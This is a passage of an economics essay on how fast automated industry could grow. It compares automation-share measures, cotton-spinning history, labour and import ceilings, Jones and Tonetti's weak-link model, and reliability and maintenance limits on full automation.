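Entries in real tables are in dollars, not tons as in this example. The main table covers what industries use up in production, such as steel and electricity. Companion tables record the machines and buildings industries own, so using only the main table leaves out the labour of replacing worn-out machines. National tables also don't show how many hours people abroad spent making imported parts.

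### What does "90% automated" mean?

People use "automation percentage" to mean several different things, and only one of them belongs in the formula. Suppose a workshop makes pumps, each requiring ten tasks and 100 hours of human work. Machines take over nine of the tasks, which used to take 50 hours at $20 an hour. The tenth task, finding and fixing faults, still takes 50 hours at $60 an hour. The machines run for 20 hours per pump and need no attention for 19 of them.

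| What somebody counts | Calculation | Automated share | Gain the formula would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-running time | 19 of 20 hours unattended | 95% | 20 times |
| Tasks | 9 of 10 | 90% | 10 times |
| Human hours | 50 of 100 hours | 50% | 2 times |
| Labour cost | $1,000 of $4,000 | 25% | 1.3 times |

The workforce can make twice as many pumps, a result that only the share of human hours gives correctly. The share of labour cost instead measures the change in the wage bill per pump, which falls by a quarter. The high pay for the tenth task also suggests that the workers who used to earn $20 an hour may not be able to do it.

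The error can also go the other way. If the tenth task took one hour and the other nine took 99, automating the nine would multiply output per worker by 100, although the share of tasks automated would still be 90%. Binder's 20-fold figure also holds only if the one remaining task in 20 takes a twentieth of the hours. If it took a fifth of them, production could grow only fivefold.

Counting tasks also treats each one as either automated or not. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) instead uses a labour-substitution ratio, so that AI can take over part of a task. In its model, the attainable ratio falls sharply as a task becomes more complex, unless developers add data, training or a larger model.

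The percentage automated also depends on which year's hours count as the original 100%. Machines in a modern spinning mill do nearly all the work that hand spinners once did, but the mill would count as 0% automated if this year's hours were the baseline.

### What happened in cotton spinning

According to an estimate from the 1830s, a British spinner could make as much yarn in a day as a hand spinner used to make in a year. With 300 working days in a year, this is a 300-fold gain, which corresponds to an automation share of about 99.7%.

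*After the great inventions* (2021), a history of technological change in the British industry, argues that people have overstated the gains from the switch from hand to machine spinning, and that larger gains came later, as the machines became bigger and faster and needed fewer workers. The formula shows how improvements that save fewer hours can raise productivity more. Suppose, for illustration, that the first machines multiplied a spinner's hourly output by 10, and later ones multiplied that by another 30. The first machines would have saved 90% of the hours needed to spin by hand, and the later ones less than 10%.

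The number of workers rose along with productivity. Between the early 1830s and the mid-1880s, the number of cotton spindles in England grew from about 10 million to 50 million, and the number of cotton workers from about 220,000 to 504,000. Spindles per worker therefore slightly more than doubled, which is what the formula gives if machines replace 54% of the work of tending each spindle. Yarn per worker probably rose by more, because the spindles also became faster. The rest of the fivefold growth in spindles came from hiring. The industry could expand this much because customers wanted far more cotton once it was cheap, and because it could get the machines, raw cotton and workers.

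A 300-fold gain in spinning productivity raised cloth output per worker by less, because people still had to grow the cotton and weave the yarn. If spinning had originally taken 70% of the hours needed to produce a piece of cloth, and nothing else had changed, each worker could have made only 3.3 times as much cloth.

### If AI did the thinking and people did the manual work

AI might automate office work and management well before robots can replace manual workers. In *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), two researchers at Forethought estimate that people could then make about 10 times as much. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they work. AI would also plan production, and people who lost office jobs could take up manual ones. Davidson and Hadshar multiply gains of about 2 times from more productive workers,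 3 times from better-run organisations and 2 times from more manual workers, then round the result from 12 to about 10.

The gain from extra manual workers comes from the basic formula with a = 50%. If thinking makes up half the human hours behind physical goods, and AI takes over all of it, the people who did that work can move to manual jobs and double the manual workforce. The other two gains come from reducing the manual hours each product needs.

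**Better-directed workers.** The estimate that AI direction could double each worker's output relies on differences between workers in the same kind of job. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) puts the standard deviation of workers' output at 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. If output is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 times the average output in a simple job and about 2 times in a moderately complex one, but only about one worker in 740 is that good. AI direction would have to bring everyone up to that level, although some of the difference presumably comes from strength, dexterity and practice, which advice can't replace.

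A reader of the essay objected that the best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low. That may be true of some jobs, but an exceptional worker's methods may also be harder to teach.

Trials of existing tools show much smaller gains in everyday work. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports on an experiment with nearly 6,000 people who pick groceries for the delivery company Instacart. Software that guided them to each product made them 3.29% faster. The study, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, found that experienced shoppers gained the most, so the software did not replace experience. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites an average gain of 14% in customer support, and 34% for novices.

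Single tasks can improve much more. *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) describes a test in which augmented reality showed people which bolt to tighten next by overlaying instructions on their view. The average time fell from 623 seconds to 339, a gain of 1.8 times, which is close to Davidson and Hadshar's figure. The number of people who made a mistake fell from 23 to none. But the gain may shrink with practice. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) describes a test of a similar guide for assembling surgical instruments. The guide was faster than a paper manual overall, but the advantage disappeared for staff who had used the instruments about four to six times before, and the guide made no significant difference to errors.

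*Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) reports an average improvement in training of about 0.6 standard deviations. If that carried over to output, workers in simple and moderately complex jobs would produce about 11–19% more. An AI that understood the whole job could do better than any of these tools, but nobody has yet shown a doubling of output across ordinary manual work.

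**Better-run firms.** The estimate of 3 times comes from studies of how much productivity differs between firms. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that an improvement of two standard deviations would raise a firm's productivity by 1.7 to 3.7 times. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* shows differences of about this size. In the average US manufacturing industry in 2021, plants at the 75th percentile produced 2.6 times as much per hour as plants at the 25th.

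However, output per hour also depends on equipment and on how much of the work suppliers do. A plant that buys finished motors produces more per hour than one that winds its own, even if it is no better run. When the Bureau counts all inputs, not just labour, the gap falls to a factor of 1.7. If productivity follows a roughly normal curve on a logarithmic scale, that gap implies that a firm improving by two standard deviations would become about 2.2 times as productive. Some of this difference may still reflect higher prices rather than better management, because the Bureau measures plants' output by revenue.

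Cotton mills provide an older comparison, in which the equipment differed less. In the late nineteenth century, Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England* compared mills that all used self-acting mules, the automatic spinning machines of the time. A mill in Oldham, near Manchester, employed 2.4 people per 1,000 spindles. One in Mulhouse, in Alsace, employed 5.8, and one in the nearby Vosges employed 8.9. The Vosges mill employed 3.7 times as many people per spindle as the Oldham mill, so organisation and skill might matter as much as Davidson and Hadshar suppose. But the mills may also have spun different grades of yarn or run their machines at different speeds.

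Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tried to improve badly run firms by giving free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. This is the best causal evidence here, and the gain is far below 3 times. However, an AI manager could change much more than a team of consultants, and it would not leave at the end of the project.

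**More manual workers.** Davidson and Hadshar write that people who switch from cognitive to manual work "could easily" double output, but they cite no data. The number of manual workers would have to double, and the new workers would need training, tools and a place to work. Some people would refuse to switch. This is still the most plausible of the three gains in principle, because it only requires people to change jobs, not to become unusually good at them.

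Multiplying the three numbers also double-counts some of the gains from better workers and better firms, because part of running a factory well is directing its workers well. If we take 1.2 times for workers (more than the average gain in the grocery and customer support trials), 2.2 times for firms and 2 times for extra people, the total is about five times. It could be higher in poorer countries, where many firms are much further behind the best.

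Davidson and Hadshar expect the tenfold increase "within a few years", which seems too soon for the supply of materials to keep up. According to one reader, a new mine takes on average more than ten years to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. One of the essay's authors replied that industry has always responded to shortages by finding new sources and substitutes, and asked how much of the delay was due to bureaucracy. AI might shorten the planning and paperwork, but people would still have to dig the mines and build the equipment for them.

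## What changes when the last human task is removed?

An industry that still needs a little human work can grow very fast until it runs out of workers, and then it has to slow down. If it needs no human work, the number of workers never limits its growth.

A region with 100,000 workers can run 100 factories if each needs 1,000 people. If machines take over 99% of the work, each factory needs only ten people, and the same workers can run 10,000 factories. If the number of factories can double every year, it grows from 100 to 10,000 in 6.6 years. The factories could build another 10,000 the year after that, but nobody would be free to run them.

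If people can supply H hours of work a year and each unit of output takes h hours of that work, annual output cannot exceed H / h. Automating a share a of the work multiplies this ceiling by 1/(1 − a). The number of doublings before the industry reaches the new ceiling is the base-2 logarithm of that factor.

| Automation share | Highest possible output | Doublings to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 |
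| 99% | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 10 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 times | 13.3 |
| 100% | no limit from labour | no limit from labour |

The share has to cover all embodied labour, including the suppliers' work.

Cutting the remaining human work to a tenth lets output double only another 3.3 times, which takes little more than three years if output doubles every year. After that, output can grow only as fast as the workforce grows and people get quicker at the remaining tasks. If the workforce and people's speed each grow by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year, however fast the machines could copy themselves.

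Growth towards a ceiling can look permanent for a long time. A hundredfold increase spread over 20 years is growth of 26% a year, and nobody could tell from the output figures that it was about to end. They would have to check how many workers were still available for the remaining tasks. A one-off increase can still be enormous, since an economy growing at 2% a year takes 233 years to grow a hundredfold.

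At full closure, energy, materials and space limit growth. Binder thinks there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, after which industry would need other sources of energy.

Energy also limits growth. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as people now use. If energy use doubled whenever output did, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet after about 13 doublings. An industry that was 99.99% automated would run out of workers at about the same point. On Earth, then, going from 99% to 99.99% automation could matter a great deal, but automating the remainder might hardly matter.

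### A fixed supply of imported parts

Imported parts can limit growth in the same way as labour. Suppose outside industry can supply 100 tons of parts a year, enough to build one 100-ton factory entirely from imports. If a factory can make 96% of the mass of each copy, each copy needs only four tons of imports, and the same supply is enough for 25 factories a year. The rate of building can rise 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, but no further.

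After that, the number of factories still grows by 25 a year until all the imports go into replacing old factories. If a factory lasts ten years, growth stops at 250 factories. If the factories made none of their own parts, it would have stopped at ten.

A single scarce import can limit growth more tightly than the total mass of imports does. If each copy's four tons of imports include 10 kg of chips, and outside industry can supply only 50 kg of chips a year, only five factories can be built a year. Cutting imports also doesn't help if labour is the tighter limit. Reducing imports from 4% to 1% raises the import ceiling from 25-fold to 100-fold growth, but an industry with only enough workers for 20-fold growth gains nothing.

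### A ceiling that keeps rising

Growth can continue without full closure if machines keep taking over more of the remaining work. Output multiplied by hours per unit cannot exceed the hours that people can supply:

Y × h ≤ H.

If total human labour (H) is fixed, residual labour per unit (h) must halve each time output (Y) doubles. More generally, if output grows at rate g and the workforce at rate n, h must fall at a rate of at least g − n.

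An industry that reached its ceiling at 90% automation and then kept doubling every year would need 95% automation after one year, then 97.5%, then 98.75%. After ten years it would need 99.99%. Each step halves the share of work left to humans, so the industry never has to reach 100%.

Part of this halving happens by itself. If 50 engineers design a factory and machines then copy it, the design hours per factory halve each time the number of copies doubles. Inspectors need about as many random samples to estimate the defect rate of two million bearings as of one million. The difficult tasks are those that people must repeat for every machine, such as repairs.

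Supervision could be one of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI automates 99% of task execution, growth will be held back by the remaining 1%, which is essential human oversight. Output could still increase a hundredfold first, and each person could supervise more machines by checking only a sample of the work. But sampling is better at finding common defects than at catching a rare decision that ruins a whole plant.

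Economists have modeled how this limit moves as automation advances. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, describes production as a long list of necessary tasks that machines gradually become able to do. In the model, growth speeds up as the cost of automation falls. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These models show that growth can be sustained without full closure, but they don't show that real tasks will be automated quickly enough.

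### Can the last tasks wait?

Binder thinks people will probably work out how to automate the last human tasks before those tasks limit production. In his example, people still do one task in 20, and the workers freed from the other 19 can keep up with it until production has grown 20-fold.

Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings. If all production quadrupled in six years, as electricity generation does in Binder's model of the early boom, and then doubled every year, it would reach the ceiling after about eight years. Developers would have those eight years to work on the last tasks, with more robots and computing power each year. Their incentive would also grow, because employers would compete for the people who could do the remaining work. Automating even half of the last 5% would allow another doubling.

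Companies automate the easy and profitable tasks first, so the last task in 20 tends to be harder or less profitable to automate than the rest. The time it took to automate the other 19 may therefore be a poor guide to how long the last will take.

Suppose the first halving of residual labour takes a year and each later one takes one and a half times as long as the one before. Five halvings then take about 13 years, instead of five years at a constant pace. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the machines could still double every year, so growth slows gradually rather than stopping suddenly at a ceiling.

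Binder gives convincing reason to expect that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not prevent a boom. His case that the boom would continue is weaker, because he qualifies it with "probably" and doesn't estimate how long the last tasks would take to automate.

### The economy as a chain of weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect much slower growth. They describe the economy as a fixed list of essential tasks. Either people or machines can do a task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. A machine can completely replace a worker within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another, just as extra engines don't make up for missing wheels.

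The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily companies can replace one task with another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, companies use σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, they need the tasks in fixed proportions. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, which makes every task a weak link.

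If Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its importance, output is

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The formula becomes much simpler when σ is one half. With two equally important tasks, it is

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂).

Output is 1 if the economy does one unit of each task. If it does two units of the first task and still one of the second, output rises to 1.33. With ten units of the first task it is 1.82, and with an unlimited amount it is 2. Similarly, on a journey in two equal stages, the second stage still takes half the original time however fast you drive the first.

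Now suppose that the first task earns a share s of all income instead of half. In a competitive market this share reflects the task's weight in the formula, so 0.5/Y₁ becomes s/Y₁ and 0.5/Y₂ becomes (1 − s)/Y₂. If Y₁ becomes unlimited, its term disappears and output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

Jones and Tonetti use the example of software, which accounts for about 2% of the US economy. Unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%.

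For other values of σ, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in January 2026 but had moved to 0.3 by March. At 0.3, unlimited software adds only 0.9% to output. They also consider an AI that does an unlimited amount of all cognitive work, and they assume that this work earns a third of all income. Output then rises by 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and by 238% if it is 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%, which fits a σ of 0.2.

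Because the answer depends so much on σ, the accuracy of its estimates matters. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and individual studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because companies that can switch a task from people to machines have more room to adjust than companies that can't.

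They also point out that the share of business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers had easily replaced other inputs, their share should have gone up. This is good evidence about computers as companies have used them so far, but AI that can take over whole jobs might have a different effect.

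### What ChatGPT made of 70 years of automation

To fit the model to US history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. No official statistics record this, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in each industry, such as fitting tyres or windscreens in car manufacturing, and to estimate how far companies had automated each one in different decades.

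According to these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and 4.2% in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, even with existing kinds of machine still improving. Past growth therefore came largely from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

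Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1.

If the number of tasks left to people falls by 1.7% a year, it halves every 41 years. An industry that doubled every year would have to halve its remaining human labour every year. Tasks and hours of work aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large explains most of the disagreement between Binder and the economists.

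### Two scenarios

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

They consider two scenarios. In one, AI continues the past pattern of automation across private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls this "Moore's Law everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The latest figures come from a talk in May, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*:

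| Scenario | Year | Growth per year | Income compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues the past | 2050 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
| | 2075 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| | 2100 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| Moore's Law everywhere | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
| | 2050 | over 13% | 23.5 times |

The faster scenario appears to start in 2020, with growth already at 4.7%. Real growth was much lower, so 2040 is better read as 20 years after such a boom begins. In the March version of the paper, income in this scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so some limit outside the model would take over.

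Long-run growth depends on the last tasks. If people always have to do 3% of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, as in an industry that keeps halving its remaining labour.

In the slower scenario, though, these three paths are almost the same for about 75 years. The last human task makes an enormous difference in this model, but only after machines have taken over nearly all the others.

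The long-run results are also less stable than the near-term ones because they depend on Φ, a measure of how strongly growth feeds back on itself through research and automation. In the middle case, growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. In January, Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 1.40 for their main scenario, which implied an explosion after about 178 years. In March they lowered it to 0.95, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year. Even in the fast scenario, where Φ is 2.06, growth takes about 40 years to explode.

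The forecasts for this century changed much less. In January the model forecast income 19% above the trend by 2060, and in May about 15% above it by 2075. In both forecasts, growth speeds up slowly.

### Similar algebra, different answers

Jones and Tonetti's 1/(1 − s) has the same form as the 1/(1 − a) behind Binder's argument. If tasks that earn 95% of income become unlimited and σ is one half, output rises 20-fold, as in Binder's example, but for a different reason.

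Binder's arithmetic works even if companies need tasks in fixed proportions, because output rises when the freed workers move to the task that machines can't do. In Jones and Tonetti's formula for unlimited tasks, workers stay in their tasks, and output rises because companies can use more of the plentiful tasks and relatively less of the scarce one. If workers move as well, the two gains multiply.

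The table shows what happens when 95% of tasks become unlimited, starting from an economy in which every task takes the same amount of labour:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if nobody moves | Output if all freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

The right-hand column is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone can do the remaining tasks and has the equipment for them.

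The result for cognitive work also depends on whether workers move to other jobs. With a σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by 19% as long as the displaced office workers stay idle and no machinery is added. If they take manual jobs and double the manual workforce, output rises by 48%. If the amount of machinery doubles too, output reaches 2.4 times its original level.

The pace of automation explains the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's full model. Immobile workers don't, because the model lets people move to the remaining tasks. Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, argues that such AI could also control robots, and concludes that machines could take over nearly every task in production within years. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation starts at a rate already seen in the whole economy, or at least in the computer industry. Accepting both sets of equations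 wouldn't settle which assumption is right.

### Objections to the slow forecast

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way to measure how much automation contributed to past growth, but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. He suggests several things the model leaves out.

One of Coey's criticisms is that companies choose what to invent. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together. Real companies would concentrate on the tasks that were holding up production, because solving those would pay best. This is probably his most important criticism, since it challenges the assumption that hard tasks will be automated after easier ones. But effort doesn't guarantee success, and developers have worked on some valuable problems, such as self-driving cars,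 for decades.

Coey also points out that the model has no separate category for AI research. AI that improved AI could speed up automation before the rest of the economy grew. It might also make other research more productive by finding and combining earlier results, whereas the model sets research productivity by a fixed formula based on the past.

He suggests adding "digital workers", whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce. This would change less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines fully replace people in any task the machines can do, and a digital worker is such a machine. A separate category would help only if digital workers could do tasks that the model's other machines can't, or if companies could produce them much faster than those machines.

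The model treats each task as done entirely by a machine or entirely by a person. In practice, AI often helps someone do a task faster. If AI sped up the last human tasks, residual labour would fall even though none of them had become fully automatic.

Coey wrote in early March about the January version, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. At the end of March, Jones and Tonetti added the computer-industry scenario, which partly answers his complaint that they were extrapolating from ordinary automation. The scenario still uses a historical rate, though a much faster one, and research in it doesn't target the tasks limiting growth.

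The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks even the faster scenario is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 instead of 13%. He argues that AI became different from earlier automation about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would hardly show the effect. He expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce his growth forecast with his own assumptions, but doesn't report having run it.

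Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is partly right, because if machines do every task, the economy can build more of whatever it lacks, which it can't do with people. But the elasticity would still determine how much a shortage of something else held back output, and he expects energy to be a weak link after 2030.

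A Google DeepMind employee raised a similar criticism after Jones's talk, according to Recall's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a machine-written summary. He said that Jones's model didn't match what the company was seeing in its own experiments. He also said it assumed that people would remain the constraint and that AI could not improve at things like coordination, judgment and taste. Jones accepted that he might have overstated the effect of the weak links. But he pointed to self-driving cars, which looked like a simple problem and took far longer than developers had predicted. He thought that automating the rest of the physical world might take 20 years or 100, but was unlikely to take five.

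This reply is reasonable about timing, but the example of one slow technology can't show how strong the weak links are across a whole economy. It also doesn't address Coey's point about directed research.

### Does machine production need childcare?

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably still do for at least several decades: looking after a dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate business deal, and rewiring a renovated building. Whether these tasks are weak links depends on what is supposed to grow.

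Gross domestic product (GDP) includes childcare, so a shortage of people to provide it can hold GDP back. Suppose people spend 70% of their income on things that machines can make and 30% on care and teaching that only people can provide. Even if the machine-made goods became unlimited, GDP would rise to only 3.3 times its starting level under the formula with a σ of one half, while the number of machines could double repeatedly over the same period.

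Binder measures physical output instead, and considers babysitters irrelevant to how fast it can grow. He leaves consumer goods out of his calculation of the fastest possible growth because manufacturers don't use them to make other things. Making the steel for a robot arm requires ore, power and furnaces, but not childcare.

The economist Pascual Restrepo similarly distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, and output continues to grow as computing power expands. People may keep some supplementary work without slowing that growth.

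By this test, three of Jones and Tonetti's five examples drop out, because machine production doesn't use sport, kindergartens or dementia care. Rewiring a renovated building is a less clear case. Somebody has to maintain old factories, but a fast-growing industry could put most of its machines into new buildings designed for robots to wire. Business deals could remain a weak link as long as separate companies own the mines, mills and factories and insist on negotiating in person.

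As long as production needs people, it also depends on childcare. A technician who repairs robots may be unable to work without someone to look after her children, and she also needs food, housing and medical care. The embodied labour in a robot doesn't normally include this support, but the robot still depends on it. On the Moon, even one resident technician would need air, water and a way home. Automating the last job in a factory therefore removes the need for all this support as well as the work itself. Even before that, according to Binder, companies with fewer staff need less office space, fewer vehicles with driver's cabs and less payroll software.

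Some human tasks outside production could also limit it. Conversable Economist lists organisational and political change among the things that could limit growth. Suppose a law required an official to approve every new factory in person. If each official could approve ten a week, 1,000 officials could approve about half a million a year. The industry could then add no more than that each year, so it could not keep doubling at a steady pace, even if machines did all the work inside the factories.

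## Why are the last human tasks the hardest to automate?

Companies first automate the tasks that are easy for machines and come up often, so the work left to people is rarer, more varied and more awkward. Machines could already do some of this remaining work, but people do it more cheaply.

### Common tasks pay for their machines

Suppose a $100,000 machine does a task that takes a worker 30 seconds, and the worker costs $40 an hour. If the task comes up 1,000 times a day, the machine saves about $83,000 a year and pays for itself in a little over a year. If it comes up once a day, the machine saves $83 a year and takes 1,200 years to pay for itself, even though the task may be no harder.

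Faults are like the second task because there are many kinds and most are rare. A production line might stop 1,000 times a year, with ten common causes accounting for 500 of the stops and 500 other causes accounting for one each. Engineers could prevent the first 500 stops by solving ten problems. To prevent half of the rest, they would have to solve another 250, each of which they see only once a year. A company with a thousand such lines would see each rare fault more often, which would make it easier to study.

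The robot maker FANUC has worked on problems of this kind for more than two decades. *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes the company's first attempt at full automation, a plant that opened in 2000 to make cabinets for robot controllers. Robots cut, bent, welded and painted the metal from the start, but short stoppages kept interrupting them. In a second building, opened in 2011, engineers rearranged the equipment, added storage between machines and gave the robots cameras. In a third building, they added automatic checks on bends and welds. When they renewed the first building in 2022, they switched some devices to wireless because the cables caused trouble. Even now, the goal for that building is to run for long hours "with minimal staff" rather than with none.

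An automated line can run for months without an operator and still need a team of engineers whenever the product changes. Freitas and Merkle reported in 2004 that engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes separately for each product.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

If a product takes n steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. For a product with 1,000 steps, the results are:

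| Success rate per step | Products made without a failure | Failures per 100 products | Human help, at 10 minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| 99.9% | 37% | 100 | 17 hours |
| 99.99% | 90% | 10 | 1.7 hours |
| 99.999% | 99% | 1 | 10 minutes |

A robot that completes 99.9% of its steps correctly would look excellent in a demonstration, but if each product took about 1,000 steps, almost two products in three would need someone's help. A whole factory would need a much more reliable robot. The NASA team's lunar factory had about a million parts. Even if each part took only one step to fit, the robot could fail at no more than one step in ten million for the factory to have a 90% chance of assembling its copy without help.

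These figures count only failures that the machines can't correct themselves, so letting a robot try again can improve them. At a new plant in Kitakyushu, the Japanese company Yaskawa uses AI-equipped robots to build other robots. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that automatic retries raised the success rate for fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%. For a product with 100 screws, that raises the share finished without help from 37% to at least 90%.

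If a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, one retry would raise the success rate to 99.99%. If the true rate is close to 99.9%, retries correct only about nine failures in ten. This is plausible, because a damaged thread would make the second attempt fail too. The faults that remain after retries are therefore the most likely to need a different approach.

A robot also has to detect its own failures. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that machines parts for robots and, according to the company, automates everything "from input to output". When a camera fails to find a part, the system repeats the step without stopping. But the company lists visual inspection and screw inspection among the processes that are difficult to automate.

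### One person for a thousand machines

Suppose 1,000 machines each need ten minutes of help every six hours. At any moment, about 28 people are busy helping them:

1,000 × 10 / 360 ≈ 28.

To keep 28 people on duty around the clock, the factory has to employ about 117 people working 40 hours a week. It needs more if calls come at random, because 28 people with no spare time would fall behind. If walking to the machine adds 20 minutes to each call, the number on duty triples to 83.

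If a call still takes ten minutes, reducing the 28 people to one requires each machine to run for about 167 hours, or nearly a week, between calls. But engineers tend to eliminate the simple faults first, so the remaining calls may take longer. If they take two hours each, the same 1,000 machines need 12 people.

Machining can already come close to this. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) dates robot cells capable of 720 hours of continuous unstaffed operation to 2002. If 1,000 machines each ran that long between ten-minute calls, they would need less than a quarter of one person's time. However, Freitas and Merkle give a figure of 72 hours for a cell that FANUC announced in June 2002, and at that rate the 1,000 machines would need two or three people. Both figures are for how long a cell can run, not the average in ordinary factories, and cutting metal blocks is among the easier jobs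 to leave unattended.

### Soft parts and unpredictable repairs

A rigid bracket is fairly easy for a robot to handle, because six numbers describe its position and orientation. A cable is harder, because it can bend into countless shapes and changes shape when the robot touches it. A person can also plug in a connector behind a panel by feel, but a robot that relies on a camera can't see what it is doing once its hand blocks the view.

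Freitas and Merkle listed routing wiring among the tasks that people still did largely by hand in 2004, and it remains a problem. IT之家's *日本工业机器人企业押注AI，欲重夺全球市场主导地位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia report, lists wiring among the jobs that Yaskawa still hopes to give to its AI robots.

Maintenance is difficult for a different reason. Parts on a production line arrive in roughly the condition their designers intended, but a broken machine could have a cracked bearing, a loose wire or a bolt rusted in place. Someone has to find the fault before they can fix it, and two breakdowns that look the same may have different causes.

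Routine maintenance is more like production, and robots already do some of it. At a plant that makes motor parts, FANUC has automated changing lathe jaws and supplying cutting fluid. Designers can also make repairs more routine by building machines from modules that a robot can swap without diagnosing the fault. Lackner and Wendt went furthest, with a design for a desert colony that melts down broken robots whole. This is wasteful for small robots and hardly possible for something as large as a steel furnace.

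### A worker in Chile

Many remaining tasks are small but far apart. In their discussion of when AI could do without people, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this matters. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work, but somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%. He also mentions people who climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

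Work scattered across many sites needs more people than the same hours of work in one place, because nobody can be in two places at once. If 10,000 sites each need five minutes of human work a day, the total is about 833 hours. About 104 people working eight-hour shifts could do that if all the sites were next to each other. If every site needs its own person on call, the work takes 10,000 people. The automation share would then greatly overstate how far the same workforce could expand production.

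Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to support a large AI population if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the number. Neither gives a calculation. Remote control could reduce the number, since one person could operate robots at many mines from an office. But the robots would need hands good enough for the last 1% of tasks, and an AI that had such robots might not need the person.

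Repair work is scattered across many places. FANUC, for example, maintains its products for as long as customers use them, from more than 280 service locations in over 100 countries, according to its integrated report.

### Who repairs the repair robots?

Under full closure, machines also have to repair the machines that do the repairs. Two robots of the same kind can repair each other, so this needn't lead to an endless series of ever more specialised repairers.

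Suppose each hour of a robot's work creates r hours of repair work, which other robots do. For every robot doing productive work, the factory then needs

1 / (1 − r)

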